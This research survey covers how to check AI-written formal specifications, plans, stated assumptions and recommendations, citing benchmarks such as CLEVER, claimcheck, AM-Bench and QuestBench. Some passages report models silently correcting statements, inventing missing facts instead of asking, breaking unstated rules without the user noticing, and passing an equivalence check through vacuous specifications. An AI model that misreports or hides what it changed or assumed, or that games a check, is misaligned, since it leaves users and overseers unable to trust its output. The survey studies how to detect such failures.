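| | Compiled | Accepted by GPT-5.2 | Rejected after compiling | Rejections classed as translation errors |
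|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 20.7% | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 59.0% | 64 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

People classified the agent's rejections. For the other rows, Opus 5.5 examined each rejection with access to Lean and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions, so Opus was reviewing some of its own work. This two-stage review found 47 of the 57 errors in rejections that people had already labelled. It found four errors among the newer models' 54 rejections, which suggests a true number of about five if it detected errors at the same rate.

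Most of the other 50 rejections were mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. It gave two identical translations grades of 10 and 2. In nine pairs where it had given the two translations different grades, Lean proved them equivalent. Most of the remaining rejections involved textbook statements that were themselves false or incomplete.

As translators improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are right. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are right.

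The 29.5-point gap therefore applies to an agent built on GPT-5.2, not to the best current models, which seem to make few errors on textbook mathematics. Their error rate is uncertain because nobody reviewed the newer models' 378 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have been trained on them.

Statements about programs may be harder to get right. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared three models that wrote specifications for C programs. GPT-5.5 made the fewest syntax errors, but in samples of 50 specifications, people judged 15 of GPT-5.5's to be correct and 14 of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's.

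Strong models can also produce unfaithful formal statements by correcting errors in the original. Four of the rejected textbook statements were false as written, and Opus 5.5 added the missing condition to three of them without saying so. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction" and counts it as a failure. It does little harm in a textbook exercise, but in a plan it could hide a conflict between the customer's requirements.

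Translation can also change a whole proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, asked to translate an incorrect written proof into Lean, produced a correct one. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof is still wrong, and a reader who trusts it because Lean checked the translation has been misled.

### Half the official answers were wrong

People who write specifications by hand make many of the same mistakes. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 programming problems, each with an English description and an official, human-written Lean specification that a model's program must provably meet. In May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters audited it in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the official one. If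 it couldn't, it had to explain which specification was at fault, ideally with a counterexample.

The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them. Five specifications had two kinds of error, so the counts below add up to 85.

| Error | What went wrong | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | The formula or condition differs from the description | 21 |
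| "And" in place of "if … then" | A rule for some inputs becomes a demand on all of them | 15 |
| Missing parentheses | Lean groups the conditions in an unintended way | 12 |
| Missing condition | A requirement in the description is absent | 8 |
| Impossible inputs | The rule covers inputs for which no output could satisfy it | 7 |
| Trivial condition | Something irrelevant always satisfies it | 5 |
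| Missing special case | For example, the empty list | 4 |
| Whole-number arithmetic | With natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0 | 4 |
| Reading past the end of a list | Lean supplies a default value | 4 |
| Mismatched types | For example, natural numbers where negative ones are needed | 3 |
| Too strict | The specification adds a requirement | 2 |

The second row is easy to get wrong. "If n is positive, the output has n items" allows any output when n = 0, but "n is positive and the output has n items" is false when n = 0, so no program can meet it for every input.

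Proving programs correct did not reliably expose these errors. Including one more problem, which had a faulty helper function, 81 entries were flawed, and Claude wrote programs with accepted proofs for 34 of them. As with the truck, mistakes that make the task easier are the most likely to go undetected. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose errors seemed to weaken the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64.

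In 13 entries, the disagreement had no single right answer because the official specification was sound but the description also allowed another reading. One CLEVER problem specifies the date format mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. CLEVER's equivalence test can also mislead, because it treats any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent. Claude passed the test twice in this way.

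### Translating back and comparing

The simplest automatic check shows a model the request and the formal statement together and asks whether they agree. Having seen a request to sort a list, however, the model may read sorting into a specification that never requires it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tried to remove this bias in October by splitting the job:

1. One model reads only the formal statement and describes it in plain English.
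2. Another model reads only the request and that description, and decides whether they promise the same thing.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification keeps everything except the last element. The first model, which hasn't seen the request, describes the specification as written, so the second model only has to detect the mismatch between "front" in the request and "last" in the description. For the faulty truck file, the description might include "a package in the truck can be unloaded in any city", which should look strange to anyone.

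Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each with a request and a formal statement. About a third of the pairs had a faithful statement that had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge could not do well just by spotting signs of editing. The statements were in three proof languages (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq) and in Dafny. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications passed Dafny's verifier. The table gives the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected.

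| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

When the first model could read the request, claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful statements. Most of claimcheck's advantage, however, comes from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, it caught 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. The single model is therefore the better choice for Lean when the main concern is missing an unfaithful statement.

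The advantage also shrinks with stronger judges. The results above used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, given both texts and the list, scored between 92% and 96%, and a version of claimcheck scored within a percentage point of that in every language. In an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, which used DeepSeek-V3, translating back did worse than asking directly.

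An ambiguous word can make the method miss an error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that people use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are zero or more. Suppose the request uses "positive" to mean above zero, but the formal statement allows zero. If the first model describes the statement as "x is positive", the two English texts match and the method misses the error. This can happen as easily with two different models as with one, because both learned the same loose usage.

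### Translating twice and asking a solver

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the final judgment with a mathematical test. A model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that English again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model identifies which step went wrong and redoes it.

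They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes. Between 45% and 67% of the rules matched at first, depending on the model and the legal code. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% matched, and the share was higher when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors.

The solver can prove that the two formal versions are equivalent, but not that either matches the original rule. Only the first step uses the original rule. If that step drops a condition and the other two make no mistakes, both formal versions lack the condition and the solver confirms that they are equivalent. The faulty truck rule would pass this way. Agreement is still some evidence of a correct translation, because a rule that a model translates differently each time is probably hard for it to translate. When a small language model compared the English texts, it flagged a change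 in meaning in 16% of the rules whose formal versions matched and 29% of those whose versions didn't.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* proposes formalizing the request in two languages with different structures and comparing the results. An error caused by one language's conventions, such as how Lean subtracts natural numbers, is less likely to appear in both versions. A misreading of the English would still affect both.

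### Probing with consequences

Another approach is to test what follows from the specification. In the truck example, a dispatcher could write a few plans that should work and a few that shouldn't, then run them all through VAL. "Load in Paris, unload in London" shouldn't work, so if VAL accepted it, that would reveal the missing precondition.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests program specifications with inputs and outputs that a correct specification must accept and others that it must reject. A specification for sorting, for instance, should reject an empty list as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2. According to Amster and colleagues, a model judge missed a quarter of the errors that these tests caught. However, the tests can find only errors that their author thought to check for, and a missing condition is often one that nobody thought of.

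General theorems have no single output to test, so Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use logical consequences:

1. A program damages the English statement in a known way, for example by dropping a condition.
2. A model suggests claims that follow from the original but not from the damaged version, or the reverse.
3. A model translates those claims into Lean.
4. Lean's automatic tools try to prove or refute that the formal statement implies each claim.

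If the formal statement implies something it shouldn't, or fails to imply something it should, the method reports an error. On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful pairs and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful pairs.

Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that one well-aimed probe exposes the hardest kind of error 31% of the time. Ten independent probes would then all miss it about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰). That assumes Lean can settle every probe, but its automatic tools failed to settle about 7% of the provable ones. The probes also depend on models to read the English and translate the claims. If the model that wrote the theorem misread the request, a similar model may derive its probes from the same misreading, in which case the theorem will pass them all.

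### Reading the specification

Someone who knows what the request meant can read the formal statement and check whether it matches. This is practical when the statement is short. For example, the truck domain has three actions, and checking them takes minutes.

People can easily miss errors when they read a formal statement. Half of the specifications published in CLEVER were wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the rejected translations, and a later check in Lean showed that the majority had approved at least three unfaithful ones. One of these had lost the condition that a is no greater than b, without which the statement is false. A missing condition is hard to notice because nothing on the page points to it.

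A correctness proof rules out a specification that no program can meet, but it can't show that the specification is strong enough to capture what was meant. *AuXSpec* (2026) supplies such proofs for all 300 problems in its test set, though it doesn't require them when accepting model-written specifications, which need only compile, pass tests and satisfy model judges.

It also helps to read the plans that the specification produces, as in PDDLCoder's review of finished plans. If a plan loads a package in Paris and then unloads it in London with no step in between, a reader will notice that nothing moved the package.

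## Can a model state what its plan assumes?

A reader can spot a step in a plan that could never work, but many steps work only if some unmentioned fact is true. An assumption is a fact that a step needs but the given information does not supply. Suppose a customer asks a dispatcher to have a package driven from Paris to a London warehouse this Saturday. The driver can unload it only if the loading dock is open, and the customer has not said whether it is.

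### Unknown is not false

PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, which is called the closed-world rule. If unloading requires an open dock, the task file doesn't list one, and no action can open one, the planner reports that no plan exists. But the dock may be open even if the customer didn't mention it.

The rule can also hide an assumption. Suppose driving to London requires that the tunnel not be closed. If the file doesn't list a closure, VAL treats "tunnel closed" as false, so the precondition holds and VAL accepts the plan, even though nobody has checked whether the tunnel is open.

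In an ordinary request, a fact that nobody mentions is simply unknown. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, classifies their responses to such gaps. Three of its classes would look like this for the delivery:

| Response | What the dispatcher reads |
|---|---|
| Fills the gap silently | The truck will arrive at 14:00 on Saturday and unload at the dock. |
| States the assumption | The truck will arrive at 14:00 on Saturday. This assumes that the dock is open then, so please confirm with the warehouse before the truck leaves. |
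| Asks and waits | Is the dock open on Saturday afternoon? |

All three answers can lead to the same delivery if the dock is open, so a test that checks only the outcome can't distinguish them. If the dock is closed, following the answer that doesn't state this assumption sends a truck on a wasted trip to London.

Whether to ask if the dock is open depends on the costs and on how likely it is to be closed. Suppose a wasted trip costs £800 and waiting for an answer costs £20. If there is a 20% chance that the dock is closed, leaving without asking costs £160 on average, so it is better to ask. If the chance is 1%, the average cost is £8, so it is better to go ahead. Stating the assumption that the dock is open takes one sentence and lets the dispatcher make that choice.

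### Models notice conflicts more often than gaps

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether 12 models would refuse to plan when they should. The researchers turned 100 solvable tasks into 400 unsolvable ones by adding contradictory requirements, leaving out necessary information, removing a tool the plan needed or making an image inaccessible. The table shows how often the models refused.

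| Model | Conflicting requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 56% | 72% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75% | 39% | 38% | 38% |
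| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76% | 31% | 29% | 84% |
| Average of all 12 | 72% | 33% | 36% | 47% |

Every model detected conflicts more often than missing information. Both halves of a conflict are in the prompt, but a model can notice a missing fact only by working out what the plan needs. Sun and colleagues report that models often invented the missing information instead of refusing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier test, in which agents tended to make up missing tool inputs rather than ask for them. We would expect such guessing if training rewards answering more than admitting ignorance.

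Better planners did not necessarily notice more gaps. On solvable tasks that required a complete plan, GPT-5 was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 19.5%, yet they refused almost equally often when information was missing. In a separate test where a tool broke but a substitute was available, no model refused more than 2% of the time, so general caution doesn't explain the high refusal rates for conflicts.

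The benchmark counted only refusals, so a plan with a clearly stated assumption probably counted as a failure. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer ones in October, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. Five models, each running in four different agent programs, made 20,160 attempts. These are the averages for the complete version and the three with something missing:

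| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because the researchers judged every attempt by the full set of rules, including those they had withheld, and gave the agents tools that could break them. An agent could comply with the withheld rules only through luck or caution. More importantly, agents finished the task as often as before, so a user would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

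The agents also rarely asked about the rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instructions, success would have risen by 3.2 percentage points when the rules were missing and 24.1 when the goal was. Since agents with complete instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time, they must have asked in roughly 4% of the attempts with missing rules and 30% of those with a missing goal. Unlike a missing goal, which keeps an agent from getting far, a missing rule can go undiscovered because the agent can finish the job without it.

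A model may also notice that information is missing and still act without it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced agents' task descriptions with an unintelligible placeholder. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the description was missing and then took an action anyway.

### Asking the right question

Models differ greatly in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for doing so and ran each 100 times on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The best rate may be below 100%, because some missing facts don't affect the result.

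A question helps only if its answer could change the plan. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could choose such a question from a list. Its planning problems were Blocksworld tasks in PDDL with a partly unknown starting state. Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, and the model hasn't been told whether block D is on B. If it is, D has to come off first, so the model should ask about D rather than a block that doesn't affect the plan. If the shortest plan is the same either way, the right choice is "No questions needed".

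Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question in 47% of the planning problems, o1-preview in 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8%. On school mathematics problems with one missing number, all three scored at least 84%. Gemini chose the right question only 54% of the time even among tasks it could solve once it had the missing fact, so planning was not the only difficulty. These models are from 2024 and January 2025, so their scores are out of date.

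*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a harder test with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. In each task, an "operator" knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and the agent can question the operator before submitting a plan.

A solver calculates how much each hidden fact matters. Every plan has a loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that cannot work. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan costs more than the best, up to 1. For the Saturday delivery, suppose that unloading at the dock costs £500 in total but works only if the dock is open, and that a depot which never closes costs £600:

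| Plan | Loss if the dock is open | Loss if the dock is closed | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the dock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Use the depot | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The value of asking whether the dock is open equals the safest plan's loss, which is 0.2 here. If the depot also cost £500, the safest plan would be best whether or not the dock was open, so asking would have no value.

The researchers paired many important facts with "twins" that sound just as important but don't affect the best plan. In a task with two vehicles, for example, one hidden fact is that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, and its twin is that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Only the deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan. The value of that fact is 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it has already learned the other hidden facts.

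| Model | Questions per task | First plan could not work | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so its main weakness was finding them. The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, which is only slightly better than asking at random. On most of the largest tasks, they no longer favored the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

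The operator, usually simulated, answered only questions about specific objects, so "Any other constraints?" revealed nothing. Tang and colleagues chose this rule because one general question would otherwise have revealed every hidden fact. A helpful dispatcher might well answer such a question, so the facts may be easier to get in practice than in the test. But when 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan didn't mention the fact that would have corrected it.

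Agents can also ask too many questions. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models only prompted to clarify either questioned every request or asked vague questions. They therefore propose training with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking questions that recover the missing information.

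An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking, for instance by looking up the warehouse's opening hours. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them.

### Working backwards to the assumptions

An agent is more likely to find the assumptions that matter if it derives them from the plan's own steps. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) describes a system that does this with formal logic and no language model. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about objects and the relations between them. In this system's graphs, a fact is unknown if the stated facts and definitions neither imply nor contradict it. Abduction means looking for facts that, if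 true, would make another fact true.

The system builds a plan in five stages:

1. It starts from the goal, finds an action that achieves it, and treats that action's preconditions as new goals.
2. If a precondition already follows from the known facts, nothing more is needed. If another action can achieve it, the system puts that action earlier in the plan. Otherwise it assumes the precondition.
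3. It looks for more basic facts that would make each assumption true, and tries to find actions that achieve those.
4. It plays the plan forward from the starting state with the assumptions added. It rejects the plan if an action has no effect when its turn comes, the facts contradict each other or the goal is not reached.
5. It ranks the surviving plans by their number of assumptions, then by their length.

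In one example, the goal is to open a door, and the only fact given is that the front-door lock is mechanical. Operating the handle opens the door, but only under four conditions:

| Condition | How the system deals with it |
|---|---|
| The lock is mechanical | Already known |
| The lock is unlocked | Turning the key achieves this |
| The door is a "secure door" | Unknown, and no action achieves it, so assumed |
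| The lock is on this door | Unknown, and no action achieves it, so assumed |

The system then tries to explain the two assumptions. By definition, a secure door is one that is both hinged and wooden. The system temporarily assumes that the door is not secure and derives that it is not both hinged and wooden. Reversing this gives the explanation: if the door is hinged and wooden, it is secure. The system finds no more basic explanation for the lock being on the door. Its final plan is to turn the key and operate the handle, assuming that the door is hinged and wooden and that the lock is on it.

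Such an explanation shows what would make an assumption true, but gives no evidence that it is true. The explanation can still help, because a person can more easily see whether a door is wooden than decide whether it meets a technical definition.

Sometimes the system can replace an assumption with an action. In another example, Amir needs training to enter a laboratory, and the training requires a certificate or a degree. The system has an action that provides the certificate but none that provides a degree, so it finds a four-step plan with no assumptions (certify Amir, train him, issue a pass, enter the lab) and a three-step plan that assumes he has a degree. It ranks the four-step plan first.

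Counting assumptions is a crude measure of risk, however. Replacing "secure door" with "hinged" and "wooden" raised the count from two to three without making the plan riskier. One doubtful assumption can also be riskier than three safe ones.

The method needs formal rules for every action, formal definitions of the terms, and a reasoner that correctly determines what follows from the facts and whether they conflict. The search has a depth limit and can miss plans. The method finds every single-fact explanation in its vocabulary, but can miss some that combine several facts. Sharafi and Shahbazi ran it on only six small benchmarks. In the worst case, it takes far more computation than ordinary planning, because a single query to the reasoner can already be extremely hard. The list of assumptions also depends on the rules, so if no rule says that the handle must not be jammed, the system never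 lists that as an assumption.

### What a confidence figure adds

A model can also give a probability that its answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in July on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with a probability of 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

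Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. This does not prove that all five were overconfident, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. A calibrated model should average no more than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were clearly unreliable.

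Other 2026 results are mixed:

- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong relation between stated confidence and accuracy, especially in reasoning models, but in one set of questions overconfidence grew with difficulty.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to accurate about itself, and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.
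- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of guessing authors' ages, found that for five of six models, stated confidence either gave no information about whether an answer was right or pointed the wrong way.

A confidence figure is therefore useful only after someone has compared that model's past figures with its results on similar tasks. None of these studies measured confidence in plans. A dispatcher also can't work out what to check from a single figure for a whole plan. If a delivery depends on an open dock, a running shuttle train and a cleared customs form, and each independently has a 90% chance of being in place, the plan has a 73% chance of working (0.9³). If the chances differed, separate figures would help the dispatcher decide which call to make first.

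### Checking the list

A stated assumption is easiest to check when it names a particular fact, a time and someone who can confirm it. The warehouse can confirm by phone that "the dock is open at 14:00 on Saturday", but not that "conditions at the destination are suitable". If the answer could still change, the driver can check again before leaving Paris.

The dispatcher can also check whether the plan depends on the assumption by asking the model to plan again with the dock closed. If the new plan still unloads there, the model has either ignored the closure or planned to open the dock.

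For a formal task, VAL can help find assumptions that the model left out. The dispatcher puts only confirmed facts into the starting state, such as that the truck and the package are in Paris, and runs the plan. VAL accepts the loading step but stops at the drive, because no confirmed route leads to London. The dispatcher adds the route as an assumption and runs the plan again. VAL then stops at unloading, because the dock is not listed as open. Once the dispatcher adds that assumption too, VAL accepts the plan. VAL treats unlisted facts as false, so it would miss an assumption that something is false. The rules should therefore require "tunnel open" and not "tunnel not closed".

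Deriving a plan's assumptions from formal rules finds every assumption those rules require, but if no action mentions customs papers, it will miss the need for them. A list in ordinary language doesn't have even that guarantee. A model could list twenty assumptions, including that the truck has fuel and the driver has a licence, and leave out any about the dock. A longer list might only make the omission harder to notice. You can always add another condition, such as that the driver doesn't fall ill, so the length of a list doesn't show that it is complete.

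To measure how often a model's lists of assumptions leave out something important, researchers can hide facts that they know would change the plan, as Tang and colleagues did, and count how many the model identifies. The count covers only the facts they thought to hide, so it can miss other important omissions.

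## What can be checked in decisions without formal rules?

Many decisions have no formal rules for a program like VAL to apply. A judge interpreting a contract, a doctor choosing a treatment and a manager choosing a supplier all work from documents in ordinary language, and careful people can disagree about the right answer. When a model recommends such a decision, readers can still check parts of the recommendation.

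### Which parts a reader can check

| What to check | Example | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A model cites a court decision for a rule. A lawyer reads the decision and confirms that it states the rule. | Whether the rule should govern this case |
| Arithmetic | At 15 mg per kg, a patient who weighs 60 kg needs 900 mg. | Whether the patient should take the drug |
| Consistency | A forecast assumes 200 orders a week on one page and 300 on another. | Which figure is more realistic |
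| Equal comparison | A report gives the five-year cost of one supplier but only the first-year cost of the other. | How much cost should matter |

Software can check some of the facts behind a decision. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) describes a business-analysis system in which a second model compares factual claims with the database results behind them. This could catch a false claim that sales fell by 8% in March, but the database results can't settle whether a fall in sales justifies closing a shop. In Toulmin's terms, such checks mostly cover the grounds of an argument, and someone still has to judge whether the grounds support the recommendation.

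### Predicting, justifying and explaining a decision

A recommendation may pass these checks and still give reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026), which is about models that account for human decisions, separates three claims that people often treat as one.

Suppose Anna turns down a coin flip that would win her £110 or lose her £100, and a model writes that she refused because losses hurt her more than equal gains please her.

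| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model can forecast that Anna will refuse. | Accuracy on choices the model has not seen |
| Rationale | The model's reason makes sense to readers. | Ratings of plausibility by readers or experts |
| Explanation | Sensitivity to losses really produced her choice. | A test that separates this cause from others |

Anna might instead dislike uncertainty of any kind. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter could make her the same offer in two ways:

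- "Here is £100. Keep it, or bet it on a coin flip that wins you £110 more or loses the £100."
- "Choose between £100 for certain and a coin flip that pays £210 or nothing."

The two bets have the same possible outcomes. If Anna cares only about the final amounts, she should choose the same way both times. If she gives losses more weight, she may refuse the first bet and accept the second, which is described without mentioning a loss.

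Wang asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to name the cause in question, rule out weaker accounts, use a test suited to that cause, and limit the claim to the people and tasks tested. One weaker account is that the model predicts the choice and then generates a reason to fit it. A researcher could tell the model that Anna accepted the flip and ask why. If the model gives an equally convincing reason for that choice, then how convincing a reason sounds is no evidence that it is the true cause.

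People also give convincing reasons for choices they didn't make. Wang cites a 2005 experiment in which participants did this after the experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of their choices. Some researchers infer that we shouldn't hold models to a higher standard than people. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's accounts of themselves at face value either.

Wang does not discuss a model's own recommendations, but the same three claims apply to them. Doctors can judge the stated reasons for a treatment by reading them but, as with plans, they need an experiment to find out whether something else, such as the patient's insurer, influenced the choice.

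### How people judge displayed reasoning

Checking a model's reasons also depends on how well people can read them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong tested six ways of displaying a model's reasoning. They recruited participants through announcements in university classes. Their analysis includes 50 of the 64 people who started.

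GPT-5 wrote all the answers to the problems, which covered arithmetic, logic and looking up facts. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that it got right in every format, then inserted one error into some of the reasoning. In the error test, each participant read one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and tried to find the faulty step.

| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct reasoning | Inserted errors located |
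|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain step-by-step reasoning better. The evidence on preference is thin, because 26% and 22% of 50 people are 13 and 11 people, a difference of two. Participants also chose the step-by-step format most often as the one where errors were easiest to detect, so many of them correctly judged which format was easiest to check.

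The false-alarm rates are also based on small numbers. Each person judged each format once in this test, and the percentages are consistent with about 2 false alarms in 26 correct answers for the step-by-step format and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems. Chance could easily produce that difference. People located 95.5% of the errors in the step-by-step format but only 57.1% in the plan-first format, a much larger gap that is harder to attribute to chance. But structure alone can't explain this gap, since people also located 90.5% of the errors in the series of smaller problems.

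The formats differed in length and wording as well as structure. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors in only two of the six formats, so the formats' scores don't all come from the same kinds of problem. Every problem had a definite right answer. The study therefore gives a firm some reason to test a format on its own staff rather than adopt it just because they like it, but little guidance on which format would help a judge or a doctor.

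### Asking models what the law means

Law is a good test of these distinctions because courts must give reasons and some judges have already consulted models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 US case, one question was whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" applied to installing an in-ground trampoline. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom reported that ChatGPT's answer was yes and suggested that judges consider models as one source on the ordinary meaning of words.

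Newsom tried again in a robbery case, where the question was whether pointing a gun at a cashier counted as "physically restraining" the cashier. He asked each of three models the same question ten times. The wording of the answers varied, but he found that they shared a "common core". AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI and Ordinary Meanings* recounts that he compared the small variations to those a survey of millions of people would find.

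The case for this method is that models have learned from far more everyday writing than any dictionary editor has read, and that asking them costs much less than a survey. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed using models to interpret contracts and called the method good enough for many cases. In the University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, Arbel writes that they also developed practices for avoiding problems such as biased prompts. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, went much further and considers Claude ready to do a judge's work. He gave it the briefs from a Supreme Court term and reported that it decided all but ten cases as the Court had.

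Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for this. They object first that the models' answers depend on things unrelated to meaning. They reran several published experiments.

One concerned a couple whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. The results of the reruns were very different:

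| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A later OpenAI model | "First" became more than twice as likely as "second" |
| The same later model, but with the answer worded "the date of the … filing" instead of "the … filing" | "Second" became five times as likely as "first" |
| A multiple-choice question | GPT-3.5 gave option A about 91%, whichever date it was |
| The spouses' names swapped, with GPT-4 Turbo | The chance of immediately answering "second" rose from 18% to 49% |

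The trampoline answer was also unstable. Newsom had first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and small differences in that definition affected the answer about the trampoline. If GPT-3.5 happened to end its list of examples with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no rose by 71%. Asking the same question ten times reveals this randomness, but it doesn't show how rewording the question would affect the answer.

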